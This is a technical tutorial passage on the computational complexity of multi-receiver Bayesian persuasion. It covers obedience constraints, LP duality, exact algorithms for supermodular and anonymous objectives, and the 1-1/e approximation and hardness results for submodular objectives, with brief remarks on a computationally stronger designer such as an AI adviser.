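# Designing and checking signals to many receivers: computational hardness and the advantage of a more capable designer

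## The signalling problem and what each party has to compute

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influencing people through information alone, without payments or threats. A designer can learn a fact that matters to other people, the receivers, and chooses what to tell them about it. The receivers know that the designer has its own aims. They draw correct inferences from what they hear and then act in their own interest. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the standard version with one receiver, and later work applied it to advertising, voting, medical research and financial regulation. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, extended it to a designer who wants a whole group to adopt a product and sends each member a separate signal.

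Choosing what to say becomes a computing problem when there is a group to persuade. Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* surveys computer scientists' early work on this problem. An ordinary computer can find the best policy quickly in some versions, but in others nobody knows a method that stays practical as the problem grows. A designer with far more computing power, such as an advanced AI adviser, might therefore influence the same people more than a weaker designer could. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the model to AI alignment. In that paper, the designer wants as many yes-or-no decisions as possible to be 1, while the receiver's welfare is the number of correct decisions.

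### One receiver: the prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, the designer is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The unknown state is whether the defendant is guilty. Before seeing any evidence, both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and this shared belief is called the prior. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

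The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The model represents this investigation as a signalling scheme, a rule that sets the probability of each signal in each state. The law requires him to report the outcome in full. If he doesn't investigate, the judge's probability that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, and she always acquits. If the investigation fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30 percent of the time.

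He can do better with a test that is deliberately imprecise. It has two outcomes, g and i. For a guilty defendant it always returns g. For an innocent one it returns g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. A judge who sees g updates her belief by Bayes's rule:

Pr(guilty | g) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for her to convict. (The usual assumption is that an indifferent receiver does what the designer prefers; a prosecutor can avoid relying on this by lowering 3/7 slightly.) The outcome g occurs with probability 0.6, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

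No scheme can raise the probability of conviction above 0.6. If the judge updates correctly, her beliefs after each signal must average out to the prior of 0.3. If she convicts with probability p, and each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, then 0.5p cannot exceed 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is the only limit Bayes's rule places on a designer, so a designer can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior. The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's test. She convicts all the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants, and correctly acquits another 40 percent, so she is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without the test.

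### Commitment

The scheme works because the prosecutor commits to it before he learns anything. If he could look at the facts first and then announce g or i as he pleased, he would always announce g. The judge would know this, so the announcement would give her no information and she would acquit everyone. The model therefore fixes the order of events: the designer commits to a scheme, chance picks the state, the scheme produces the signals, and the receivers act.

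Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases where something outside the model enforces it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. Schools choose a coarse grading policy and then apply it to every student. For automated systems, Dughmi adds that a designer can publish the source code of its scheme, and receivers can test over time whether the signals they get match it. A designer who deals with the same receivers repeatedly also has a reputation to protect.

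Even where none of this holds, the model gives an upper bound on the designer's payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a designer who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. A designer can sometimes reach this bound without commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a designer who gathers information privately and then chooses what to disclose to a receiver who does not know how many experiments the designer was able to run. Under general conditions, the designer still gets the full-commitment payoff. However, the model assumes that disclosures are verifiable, which is a much stronger assumption than allowing only bare announcements.

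### Many receivers with two actions each

Suppose there are n receivers, each of whom chooses whether to act (1) or not (0). They might be investors whom a manager wants in a project, or opinion leaders on a social network. Let λ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let uᵢ(θ) be receiver i's payoff from acting minus the payoff from not acting in that state, which may be negative. The designer's objective is f(θ, S), the designer's payoff in state θ when S is the set of receivers who act. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) adopts two simplifications from Arieli and Babichenko's model. The objective is monotone, meaning that an additional receiver acting never hurts the designer, and there are no externalities, meaning that one receiver's action does not affect another's payoff.

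The designer may have to send every receiver the same public signal, or may be able to send each one a private signal. Dughmi gives a small example where the difference is large. A professor writes about a student to two fellowship programmes. The student is excellent with probability 1/3 and weak with probability 2/3. A programme gains 1 by funding an excellent student, loses 1 by funding a weak one, and gets 0 if it makes no award. The professor gets 1 if at least one programme funds the student.

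With a public letter, the professor's best strategy is to write "award" for every excellent student and for half of the weak ones. Exactly half of the students with an "award" letter are then excellent, so both programmes pay for them. This happens with probability 2/3. The professor can do better with private letters. For an excellent student, both programmes read "award". For a weak one, a coin toss decides which programme reads "award" and which reads "don't award". Half of the students for whom a given programme reads "award" are still excellent, so it pays for them. At least one programme therefore pays for every student, and the professor always gets 1.

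### Why recommendations are enough

The designer only needs to consider signals that name an action, although a signal could be anything from a number to an hour of conversation. Searching for a good scheme among all possible signals would be hopeless. Suppose three different signals all lead the judge to convict, and the designer replaces them with the single signal "convict". The judge now knows only that one of the three came up. Her expected gain from convicting rather than acquitting is a weighted average of her gains under the three original signals. None of those gains was negative, because convicting was her best choice after each signal, so convicting is still her best choice. Each verdict also has the same probability in each state as before, so neither party's payoff changes.

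A direct scheme is one whose signals are recommended actions. It is obedient if following the recommendation is each receiver's best choice given what the signal reveals. Computer scientists often call this property persuasiveness, and in some papers it is called incentive compatibility. With private signals and no externalities, the designer can merge signals separately for each receiver. A public signal is the same for everyone, so the designer merges only signals after which exactly the same people act, and publicly recommends an action by announcing the whole set S of people who should act.

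This difference decides what obedience requires. For private signals, let φ(θ, S) be the probability that the designer recommends acting to exactly the receivers in S when the state is θ. Receiver i does not see S. All that matters to her is the total probability of being told to act in state θ, which is the sum of φ(θ, S) over all sets S that contain her; call it xᵢ(θ). She is willing to act on the recommendation if

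Σ_θ λ(θ) xᵢ(θ) uᵢ(θ) ≥ 0, for each receiver i.

The left side is her expected gain from acting, up to division by the overall probability of the recommendation, which is positive and leaves the sign alone. For a public scheme with probabilities π(θ, S), every receiver learns the full set S and updates on it, so the condition has to hold set by set:

Σ_θ λ(θ) π(θ, S) uᵢ(θ) ≥ 0, for each set S and each receiver i in S.

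The professor's private scheme passes the private test. Each programme reads "award" with probability 1 for an excellent student and 1/2 for a weak one, so the sum for each programme is 1/3 × 1 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 × (−1) = 0. The scheme fails if the professor publishes the same letters. The announcement "programme A should award, programme B should not" occurs only when the student is weak, so the sum for programme A is 2/3 × 1/2 × (−1) = −1/3, and A refuses. Leaking private recommendations can therefore break a scheme that was obedient before the leak.

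Both inequalities cover only the recommendation to act. A receiver told not to act must also be willing to follow that recommendation, which for private signals means Σ_θ λ(θ)(1 − xᵢ(θ)) uᵢ(θ) ≤ 0. Dughmi and Xu omit this condition. The omission is harmless for a monotone objective, because if a receiver would rather act even when told not to, the designer can tell her to act every time, and she will still obey and the designer will be no worse off. Someone who checks a scheme without knowing the designer's objective has to test both conditions, because the designer may want to keep some receivers from acting.

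### How large a scheme can be

A group of n receivers has 2ⁿ subsets, and a direct scheme may give each subset its own probability in each state. Two receivers therefore need 4 numbers per state, ten need 1,024, and thirty need more than a billion. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) lets receivers have more than two actions, and with k actions each the count grows to kⁿ. The number of obedience inequalities also depends on whether signals are private or public. With thirty receivers, the recommendation to act gives 30 inequalities under private signals and 30 × 2²⁹, about 16 billion, under a public signal.

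The n totals xᵢ(θ) for each state are enough to test private obedience, but recording only these totals does not solve the problem because they omit which receivers act together. In the fellowship case, that accounted for the entire difference between 2/3 and 1.

Most of the 2ⁿ numbers can be zero, though. Dughmi and Xu note that some optimal private scheme uses a number of sets that grows only in proportion to n times the number of states. Dughmi gives a smaller bound for public signals, where the best scheme needs no more signals than there are states. The best scheme therefore has a short description in both cases, and the difficulty is finding which few of the 2ⁿ sets belong in it. When channels are between private and public, an optimal scheme may not be possible with so few signals. Zabarnyi (2026), in *Designing Information in a Forest*, studies organisations in which superiors see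 what their subordinates see, and finds optimal schemes that may need exponentially many signals, for which only a compressed description is practical.

### Kinds of objective

The difficulty of the search depends largely on the shape of the objective. In Zabarnyi's running example, a supplier wants managers to buy a product, and each shape has a business meaning. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

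| Objective | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each receiver who acts adds a fixed amount | One manager's order earns 3, another's earns 5, and both together earn 8 |
| Submodular | A receiver adds less, or at least no more, when others already act | The two managers serve overlapping markets: 3 and 5 alone, 6 together |
| Supermodular | A receiver adds more, or at least no less, when others already act | The two managers serve complementary markets: 3 and 5 alone, 12 together |
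| Anonymous | Only the number who act counts | The supplier gets 1 if at least two of three managers buy, whoever they are |

An objective is submodular if f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T) for all sets S and T, and supermodular if the reverse inequality always holds. Additive objectives satisfy both conditions with equality, and papers often call them modular or linear. "Symmetric" is another word for anonymous. The professor's objective, at least one award, is both anonymous and submodular. The supplier's target of two managers out of three is anonymous but neither submodular nor supermodular, since the first and third buyers add nothing and the second adds the full value.

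The shape of the objective also affects how the designer wants to correlate the recommendations. Diminishing returns favour spreading them out, as in the professor's coin toss. If the professor instead needed both awards, the objective would be supermodular, and the best plan would be to persuade both programmes together, which a public letter can do with probability 2/3. If the professor simply counted awards, public and private letters would both yield 4/3 on average. Correlation has no value under such an additive objective, so with private signals the designer can treat each receiver as a separate prosecutor-and-judge problem.

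### What "hard to compute" means

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, which here is roughly the number of receivers and states. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as n³. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion steps, which a laptop can run in moments, while an exponential count such as 2ⁿ is a number with about 300 digits. Faster machines help little with exponential growth. With a thousand times the computing power, an algorithm that takes n³ steps can handle ten times as many receivers, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about ten more.

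The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of "yes" takes polynomial time to check. An example is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take very long, but checking one is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, so hardness theorems usually carry the condition "unless P = NP".

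A designer who cannot find the best scheme may settle for a good one. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the fraction of the best possible value that it is guaranteed to reach. For private signals and submodular objectives, Dughmi and Xu's algorithm guarantees a ratio of 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, minus an arbitrarily small loss. (Some papers state the same guarantee as the reciprocal, e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.) A polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, is stronger because it comes within any fixed error ε of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size n. The exponent may rise steeply as ε shrinks, for example from n¹⁰ for an error of 0.1 to n¹⁰⁰ for an error of 0.01. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS, rules this out by requiring the running time to be polynomial in 1/ε as well.

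Obedience can also be approximate. A scheme is ε-obedient if a receiver who follows it loses at most ε compared with her best choice. A bi-criteria approximation is nearly optimal for the designer and nearly obedient. Relaxing obedience is sometimes necessary to get close to the optimum. Dughmi reports that when the designer knows the prior only through random samples, in some cases every optimal scheme is far from obedient and every obedient scheme is far from optimal.

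Quasi-polynomial time, with step counts such as n^(log n), lies between polynomial and exponential time. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which is impractical but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Problems solvable in quasi-polynomial time are probably not NP-hard, because if one were, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. To show that such problems have no polynomial algorithm, researchers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. A hardness result based on this hypothesis is weaker evidence than one based on P ≠ NP, because the hypothesis could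 be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

All these results concern the worst case. NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some instances, where an instance is a particular prior with its payoffs and objective. An algorithm may still work on most instances, or on the ones that come up in business or politics, and for five receivers NP-hardness has no practical meaning. So a proof of hardness does not guarantee that a powerful designer will outdo a modest one on a given case, where a simple rule may already be optimal. The powerful designer also faces the same worst-case limits, because the theorems cover every polynomial-time algorithm, including any that an AI system might invent.

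### Who has to compute what

The designer has the most to compute. It must choose a scheme before the state is known, taking all the receivers into account. What counts as finding a scheme depends on how the designer knows the prior. If the prior is an explicit list, Dughmi and Xu expect the scheme to be a list too, giving the sets it uses and their probabilities. If the designer can only sample states, they accept a program that takes the actual state and produces the recommendations for it. Such a program may be easier to find than the value of the best scheme. In an example from Dughmi, a single receiver picks one of many independent options of different quality, and no polynomial-time algorithm computes the best scheme's value unless a conjecture about counting problems, akin to P ≠ NP, is false. When Dughmi wrote, it was an open question whether a fast program could still issue the optimal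 recommendations one state at a time.

A receiver has much less to compute than the designer. With private signals, she needs the prior, her own payoffs, and the probability xᵢ(θ) of her own recommendation in each state, which she multiplies and adds once per state. She can ignore the designer's objective and the other receivers' payoffs. Without externalities, she can also ignore whether the others obey, because following the recommendation is best for her either way. However, the probabilities xᵢ(θ) can be hard to obtain. If the designer publishes them truthfully, the sum takes seconds. If the designer publishes only a program, she has to estimate them by running it many times, and if it publishes nothing, she can rely only on the designer's record.

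An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a scheme without having designed it, may need to compare the signals sent with the scheme the designer announced, which requires records and statistical tests. The auditor may also need to verify obedience for every receiver, which takes a handful of sums for private signals and possibly billions for a public one. Finding out what the designer wants is a separate task, because the objective f appears in neither obedience inequality. A scheme can therefore pass every obedience test while serving an undisclosed aim.

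### What gives a designer its power

Superior computing is only one possible explanation for a designer's success in steering people. It played no part in the prosecutor's gain, because the best scheme takes only a few lines of arithmetic to work out.

A designer must first know more about the state than the receivers do, or it has nothing to reveal. How much of the state it sees also matters. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, isolate this effect with an example in which a receiver's payoff from acting is the sum of two independent parts, each equally likely to be 1 or −2. She acts if her expected payoff is at least 0. A designer who sees both parts can send the same signal in every case except the one where both are bad. The expected sum given that signal is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, so she acts with probability 3/4. If separate sources observe the two parts and neither knows the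 other's result, the highest probability the designer can arrange in advance is 3/5. Computation doesn't explain the gap, because there are only four possible states. The loss can be much larger in other cases, but Jia and colleagues prove that, however many independent parts there are, a designer relying on separate sources achieves at least 1/144 of the square of what a fully informed one achieves.

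When the judge has only the prosecutor's word to go on, the prosecutor's entire 0.6 depends on the power to commit. Control of the channel raised the professor's success from 2/3 to 1, but it also requires that the receivers have no other source of information. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge who has seen g would benefit from even a little further evidence. She is exactly undecided at that point, so any extra fact can tip her towards the better verdict.

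Computing power helps a designer only when the other advantages are in place and the best scheme is hard to find. Measuring its contribution requires comparing two designers who see the same state, can make the same commitments, use the same channel, and differ only in how well they search for a scheme. If an AI adviser outperforms a human one after reading ten times as many files, or by writing to each client separately when the human addressed a meeting, its success may be due to the extra information or the separate messages rather than to better search.

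## How to compute the best private signals, and when this is hard

For some objectives, a fast algorithm finds the best private scheme, so a stronger computer cannot improve on it. For others, every fast algorithm falls short of the optimum on some instances by a provable amount. This section still assumes that each receiver has two actions and that there are no externalities.

### An example with nine receivers

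Dughmi and Xu give a family of examples whose two-receiver case is the professor's letters. With nine receivers, the state is good with probability 0.1 and bad with probability 0.9. A receiver who acts gains 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. The designer gets 1 if at least one receiver acts, and 0 otherwise.

Obedience limits how often each receiver can act. In the good state, the designer should always recommend acting. If it also recommends acting with probability x in the bad state, the receiver's expected gain is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × x, which is at least 0 only if x is at most 1/9. Each receiver therefore acts with total probability at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2.

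Under a public signal, nine identical receivers with the same information all act or all refrain. The probability that at least one acts therefore equals the probability that any given receiver acts, so the public value is 0.2. With private signals, the designer can pick one receiver at random in the bad state, tell her to act, and tell the other eight not to. Each receiver is still told to act with probability 1/9 in the bad state, so she obeys. Exactly one receiver now acts whenever the state is bad, and the private value is 1.

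These recommendations are anti-correlated, meaning that a recommendation to one receiver makes a recommendation to another less likely. If the designer drew each one independently, at least one receiver would act in the bad state with probability 1 − (8/9)⁹, or about 0.65, and the designer would get about 0.69 overall. The designer gets 0.2 from the public signal and 1 from the anti-correlated recommendations, although each receiver learns the same amount about the state under all three schemes. With n receivers and a good state of probability 1/(n + 1), the public value falls to 2/(n + 1) while the private value stays at 1.

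The advantage shrinks as the designer needs more receivers to act. Suppose at least k of the nine must act. In the bad state, the expected number who act is at most 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the probability that k or more act is at most 1/k. The designer reaches this limit by picking k receivers at random with probability 1/k and nobody otherwise. The private value is then 0.1 + 0.9/k, which is 0.55 for two receivers, 0.4 for three, and 0.2 for all nine. A public signal does just as well when all nine must act.

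### The linear program and its dual

A little reasoning about averages solves this example because the receivers are identical. In general the designer has to solve a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities φ(θ, S) of a direct private scheme:

maximise Σ_θ λ(θ) Σ_S φ(θ, S) f(θ, S)

subject to

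- Σ_θ λ(θ) xᵢ(θ) uᵢ(θ) ≥ 0 for each receiver i, where xᵢ(θ) is the sum of φ(θ, S) over the sets S that contain i;
- Σ_S φ(θ, S) = 1 for each state θ;
- φ(θ, S) ≥ 0 for each θ and S.

Standard software solves linear programs in time polynomial in their size, but this one has 2ⁿ unknowns per state. It has few constraints, however, apart from the requirement that probabilities are not negative. This suggests working with its dual, a minimisation problem that has one variable for each constraint of the original, one constraint for each unknown, and the same optimal value. After a substitution that removes some auxiliary variables, Dughmi and Xu's dual is:

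minimise Σ_θ y(θ)

subject to

- y(θ) ≥ λ(θ) [ f(θ, S) + Σ_{i in S} αᵢ uᵢ(θ) ] for each state θ and each set S;
- αᵢ ≥ 0 for each receiver i.

The variable αᵢ acts as a penalty rate for violating receiver i's obedience constraint. Suppose a designer may break the obedience constraints, but its payoff falls by αᵢ for every unit that receiver i expects to lose by acting and rises by αᵢ for every unit she expects to gain. This designer picks the best set S in each state, and the bracket above is its net payoff. It does at least as well as any designer with an obedient scheme, because it could use the same scheme and the total adjustment to its payoff would not be negative. Any choice of penalty rates therefore gives an upper bound on the value of the original problem, and the dual finds the rates that give the lowest bound.

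In the example with nine receivers, where at least two are needed, suppose every price is 1/2. In the bad state, two receivers bring in 1 and cost 2 × 1/2 = 1, a larger set costs more, and a single receiver brings in nothing, so the best net payoff is 0. In the good state, the designer picks all nine and gets 1 + 9 × 1/2 = 5.5. The bound is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.55. The scheme described above reaches this bound, so no private scheme does better.

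### Why signalling is equivalent to choosing a set

With 100 receivers and two states, the dual has 102 variables but more than 10³⁰ constraints. The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without listing the constraints. It starts with a large ellipsoid that contains the solution and tests the point at the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid where every point violates that constraint and encloses the other half in a smaller ellipsoid. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of variables and does not depend on the number of constraints.

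Each round needs a quick way to find a violated constraint. For given prices, the constraints for state θ all hold if y(θ) is at least λ(θ) times the highest value that the bracket takes over all sets S. If y(θ) is smaller, the set with that highest value identifies a violated constraint. So the designer only needs a fast algorithm for one task:

find the set S that maximises f(θ, S) + Σ_{i in S} wᵢ, for any weights wᵢ, positive or negative.

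Here the weight wᵢ is αᵢ uᵢ(θ). After the ellipsoid method finishes, the designer can restrict the original program to the sets that came up during the run. There are polynomially many of these sets, and ordinary software finds the best probabilities for them.

Dughmi and Xu also prove the converse, that for monotone objectives a fast algorithm for private signalling yields a fast algorithm for this set-choosing task. Their proof has four steps.

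1. Construct a signalling problem with two equally likely states. Receiver i gains 1 by acting in the good state and loses 1/aᵢ by acting in the bad one, where aᵢ is any number between 0 and 1. An optimal scheme recommends acting to everyone in the good state, and in the bad state obedience lets it recommend acting to receiver i with probability at most aᵢ. The signalling algorithm therefore finds the distribution over sets with the highest average f in which each receiver i appears with probability at most aᵢ.
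2. The dual of that problem is to minimise Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ + v subject to Σ_{i in S} zᵢ + v ≥ f(S) for every set S. The signalling algorithm thus solves this minimisation for every choice of the numbers aᵢ.
3. The ellipsoid method also works in reverse. Anyone who can minimise every weighted sum over a region can test whether a point lies in it and, if not, find a constraint that the point violates.
4. Set each zᵢ to −wᵢ. The point now lies in the region exactly when v is at least the maximum of f(S) + Σ_{i in S} wᵢ. Repeatedly halving the range of possible v locates this maximum, and the constraint violated just below it gives the set S.

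The two problems are therefore equally hard up to polynomial factors. The number of states hardly matters. The converse needs only two, so if a kind of objective is easy in all two-state problems, it is also easy when the prior lists many states. The difficulty comes entirely from the objective, so studying the choice of a set is enough to determine whether private signalling is hard, without considering beliefs.

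### Objectives with an exact solution

A supermodular objective stays supermodular when the designer adds a weight for each receiver, and polynomial algorithms exist for maximising any supermodular function over all sets. So, by the equivalence, the designer can compute an exactly optimal private scheme. In the nine-receiver example, suppose the designer gets 1 for each receiver beyond the first who acts. The best scheme persuades all nine together with probability 0.2, which gives an expected payoff of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

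Anonymous objectives are even simpler. Among all sets of k receivers, the best consists of the k receivers with the highest weights, because f has the same value for every set of size k. The algorithm sorts the receivers by weight, tries every k from 0 to n, and keeps the best result. For example, suppose the supplier gets 1 if at least two of three managers buy, and the managers' weights are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9. Choosing nobody gives 0, the first manager gives −0.2, the first two give 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and all three give 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the best set is the first two.

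For two states, Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, had already solved every monotone anonymous objective by a different route. They describe each receiver by a single number, the persuasion level aᵢ, which is the highest probability with which the designer can get her to act in the bad state. In the nine-receiver example every level is 1/9. Their algorithm uses a formula from Arieli and Babichenko for the highest probability with which exactly k receivers can act in the bad state. With the levels in descending order, it is the smallest of the numbers

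(aₘ₊₁ + … + aₙ) / (k − m), for m = 0, 1, …, k − 1,

or 1 if that is smaller. Each number is a limit for a simple reason. Set aside the m receivers who are easiest to persuade. Any group of k still contains at least k − m of the others, and their persuasion levels have to pay for those places. Arieli and Babichenko prove that the tightest of these limits is reachable.

In an example from Zabarnyi, two states are equally likely, and each of three receivers gains 1 by acting in the good state. By acting in the bad state, the first loses 1 and the other two lose 2 each, so the persuasion levels are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The designer gets 1 if at least two receivers act. For k = 2, the two ratios compared in the formula, (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/2 and (1/2 + 1/2)/1, both equal 1, so two receivers can act every time the state is bad. The designer always tells the first receiver to act and, in the bad state, tosses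 a coin to choose which of the other two to tell as well.

The equivalence also covers objectives outside the named classes. Suppose the supplier earns a different margin on each manager's order and also gets a bonus for every region in which most managers buy. This objective is not anonymous, and in general it is not submodular or supermodular either. The supplier can still compute the best scheme exactly, because the set-choosing task splits into one sorting problem per region.

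### Diminishing returns: 63 percent of the optimum

With a submodular objective, the set-choosing task becomes NP-hard. If receivers are opinion leaders with overlapping audiences, and each has a cost, whether one is worth her cost depends on who else is in the set. The designer therefore can't choose the set from a fixed ranking of receivers. Dughmi and Xu instead guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the optimal payoff, minus an error ε that the designer can choose (with payoffs scaled so that the highest is 1).

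They first prove that the designer loses little by using only a few recommendation profiles, where a profile is a list of who should act. For any monotone objective, some obedient scheme comes within ε of the optimum by choosing uniformly, in each state, from a list of

K = 108 n log(2n|Θ|) / ε³

profiles, where |Θ| is the number of states. With 100 receivers, two states and ε = 0.1, K is about 65 million, a tiny number beside the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. (For nine receivers it is about 3.5 million, although only 512 sets exist, so the result is useful only for large groups.)

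The proof draws the profiles at random from an optimal scheme. Random sampling would normally break some obedience constraints slightly, so Dughmi and Xu adjust the scheme beforehand. If a receiver hears "act" with probability below ε/(3n) in a state where acting hurts her, they drop that recommendation. They then multiply the probabilities of the remaining harmful recommendations by 3/(3 + ε), which gives the obedience constraints some slack. Each adjustment lowers the designer's payoff by at most ε/3, and sampling lowers it by at most another ε/3. With K samples per state, all sampling errors stay within the slack with positive probability, so at least one suitable list exists.

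The proof does not provide the list, and searching through all possible lists would take far too long. The algorithm therefore replaces each yes-or-no entry in a profile by a probability between 0 and 1, and draws the recommendations within a profile independently. The designer's expected payoff from one such profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the multilinear extension of f:

F(x) = Σ_S f(S) × Π_{i in S} xᵢ × Π_{i not in S} (1 − xᵢ).

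If the designer needs at least one receiver to act, F is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − xᵢ). When every xᵢ is 1/9, this gives the 0.65 in the nine-receiver example. The general formula for F sums over all 2ⁿ sets, but the algorithm can estimate F by drawing random sets.

The last ingredient is continuous greedy, a method by Calinescu, Chekuri, Pál and Vondrák. The designer fixes all recommendations that are good for the receiver at probability 1 and starts the harmful ones at 0. At each step it estimates how fast the payoff would rise with each probability, solves a small linear program to find the obedient plan with the highest total gain at those rates, and moves a short way in that direction. Because of diminishing returns, the payoff along the best direction always rises at a rate at least equal to the gap between the current payoff and the optimum. The gap therefore shrinks at least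 as fast as e⁻ᵗ, and at most 1/e of it is left after one unit of time. The end point is an average of obedient plans, so it is obedient too. To send signals, the designer observes the state, picks one of that state's K profiles at random, and draws each receiver's recommendation with the probability in the profile.

For submodular objectives, the best scheme with independent recommendations, which needs only a single profile, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum. With two states, one such scheme can be written down without knowing the objective. With many states, the designer also has to find good probabilities, and continuous greedy guarantees only 1 − 1/e of the best independent scheme. Multiplying the two guarantees gives only about 40 percent of the optimum. A long list of profiles can represent correlated recommendations, so the factor of 1 − 1/e applies only once.

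Babichenko and Barman's algorithm for two states avoids the additive error and guarantees a ratio of 1 − 1/e − ε. It divides the bad state into n⁴(n + 1) equally likely slots and lets each receiver act in a share of slots no larger than her persuasion level. It handles receivers whose levels are below 1/n² separately. With nine receivers, there are 65,610 slots, and each receiver could act in 7,290 of them. Filling the slots to maximise the average payoff is then a standard submodular maximisation problem.

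### Why no fast algorithm can guarantee more

Babichenko and Barman show that guaranteeing any constant fraction larger than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, even with two states. They sketch the argument, which relies on earlier work about auctions by Khot, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta.

The starting point is a puzzle called label cover. Every point in a two-sided network must receive one label from a short list, and each link has a rule that sets which label on the right goes with each label on the left. It is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some labelling satisfies every rule from networks in which every labelling breaks a substantial share of them. Khot and colleagues translate each network into an auction of n goods to m bidders, who all value bundles of goods by the same monotone submodular function f. If some labelling satisfies every rule, the auctioneer can divide the goods so that the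 bidders' total value reaches a threshold τ. If every labelling breaks a substantial share of the rules, no division gets much above (1 − 1/e)τ.

Babichenko and Barman treat each good as a receiver and each bundle as a set of receivers who hear "act" in the bad state. Every receiver has persuasion level 1/m. A division of the goods into m bundles then gives a signalling scheme in which the designer picks one of the bundles at random. Each good is in exactly one bundle, so each receiver acts with probability 1/m, as obedience requires, and the designer's average payoff in the bad state is τ/m.

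The other case takes more work because a designer has more freedom than an auctioneer. It can use any distribution over sets that respects the persuasion levels, including sets that could never come from a division of goods. Babichenko and Barman argue that the auction proof still works if probabilities replace numbers of bidders throughout. Lastly, they make the good state very rare, because the designer's certain success in that state would otherwise narrow the gap between the two cases. They also raise the receivers' gains in the good state to keep the persuasion levels unchanged.

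A polynomial-time algorithm with a better ratio could distinguish the two cases and so solve an NP-hard problem. The ratio 1 − 1/e arises in roughly the same way as the 0.65 in the nine-receiver example. If a perfect labelling exists, the designer can use sets that fit together without overlapping, like single receivers who take turns, but otherwise it can do little better than sets that overlap as if at random. For submodular objectives, then, unlimited computing power can multiply the payoff a modest designer can guarantee by at most about 1.58.

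### When the designer does not know what receivers want

So far the designer has known every receiver's payoffs. An adviser who writes to thousands of clients often knows only that each is one of a few types, such as cautious or bold. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) studies this case when the probability of each combination of types is known. It proves that for every constant α above 0, computing a scheme worth at least α times the optimum is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even 1 percent of the optimum. This holds for an anonymous objective, where the designer gets 1 if at least two receivers act, and for a supermodular one, where the designer gets 1 for each receiver who acts beyond the first. Fast algorithms can solve both exactly when the payoffs are known.

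A direct signal now has to specify which of the receiver's types should act. With two types there are four signals: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. With m types there are 2ᵐ. Obedience has to hold for every type assigned to act, and all these types have the same belief about the state because they see the same signal.

The proof uses this shared belief. It again starts from label cover, but in a version with a much wider gap. For any ε chosen in advance, either some labelling satisfies every rule or every labelling satisfies less than a fraction ε of them. The signalling problem has one receiver for each point of the network, one rare state for each label, and one ordinary state that occurs nearly always. Each receiver has one type for each label, plus a type that never acts. The type for a given label gains 1/2 by acting in the state for that label, loses 1 by acting in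 the state for any other label, and loses a tiny amount by acting in the ordinary state.

The designer can persuade this type to act in the ordinary state by sending the same signal in that state as in the rare state for the type's label. But no signal can persuade two types of the same receiver, because the type for label A acts only if the receiver thinks state A is at least twice as likely as state B, and the type for label B acts only if she thinks B is at least twice as likely as A. So the signals sent in the ordinary state assign one label to each point of the network, the label of the type that the receiver's signal can persuade.

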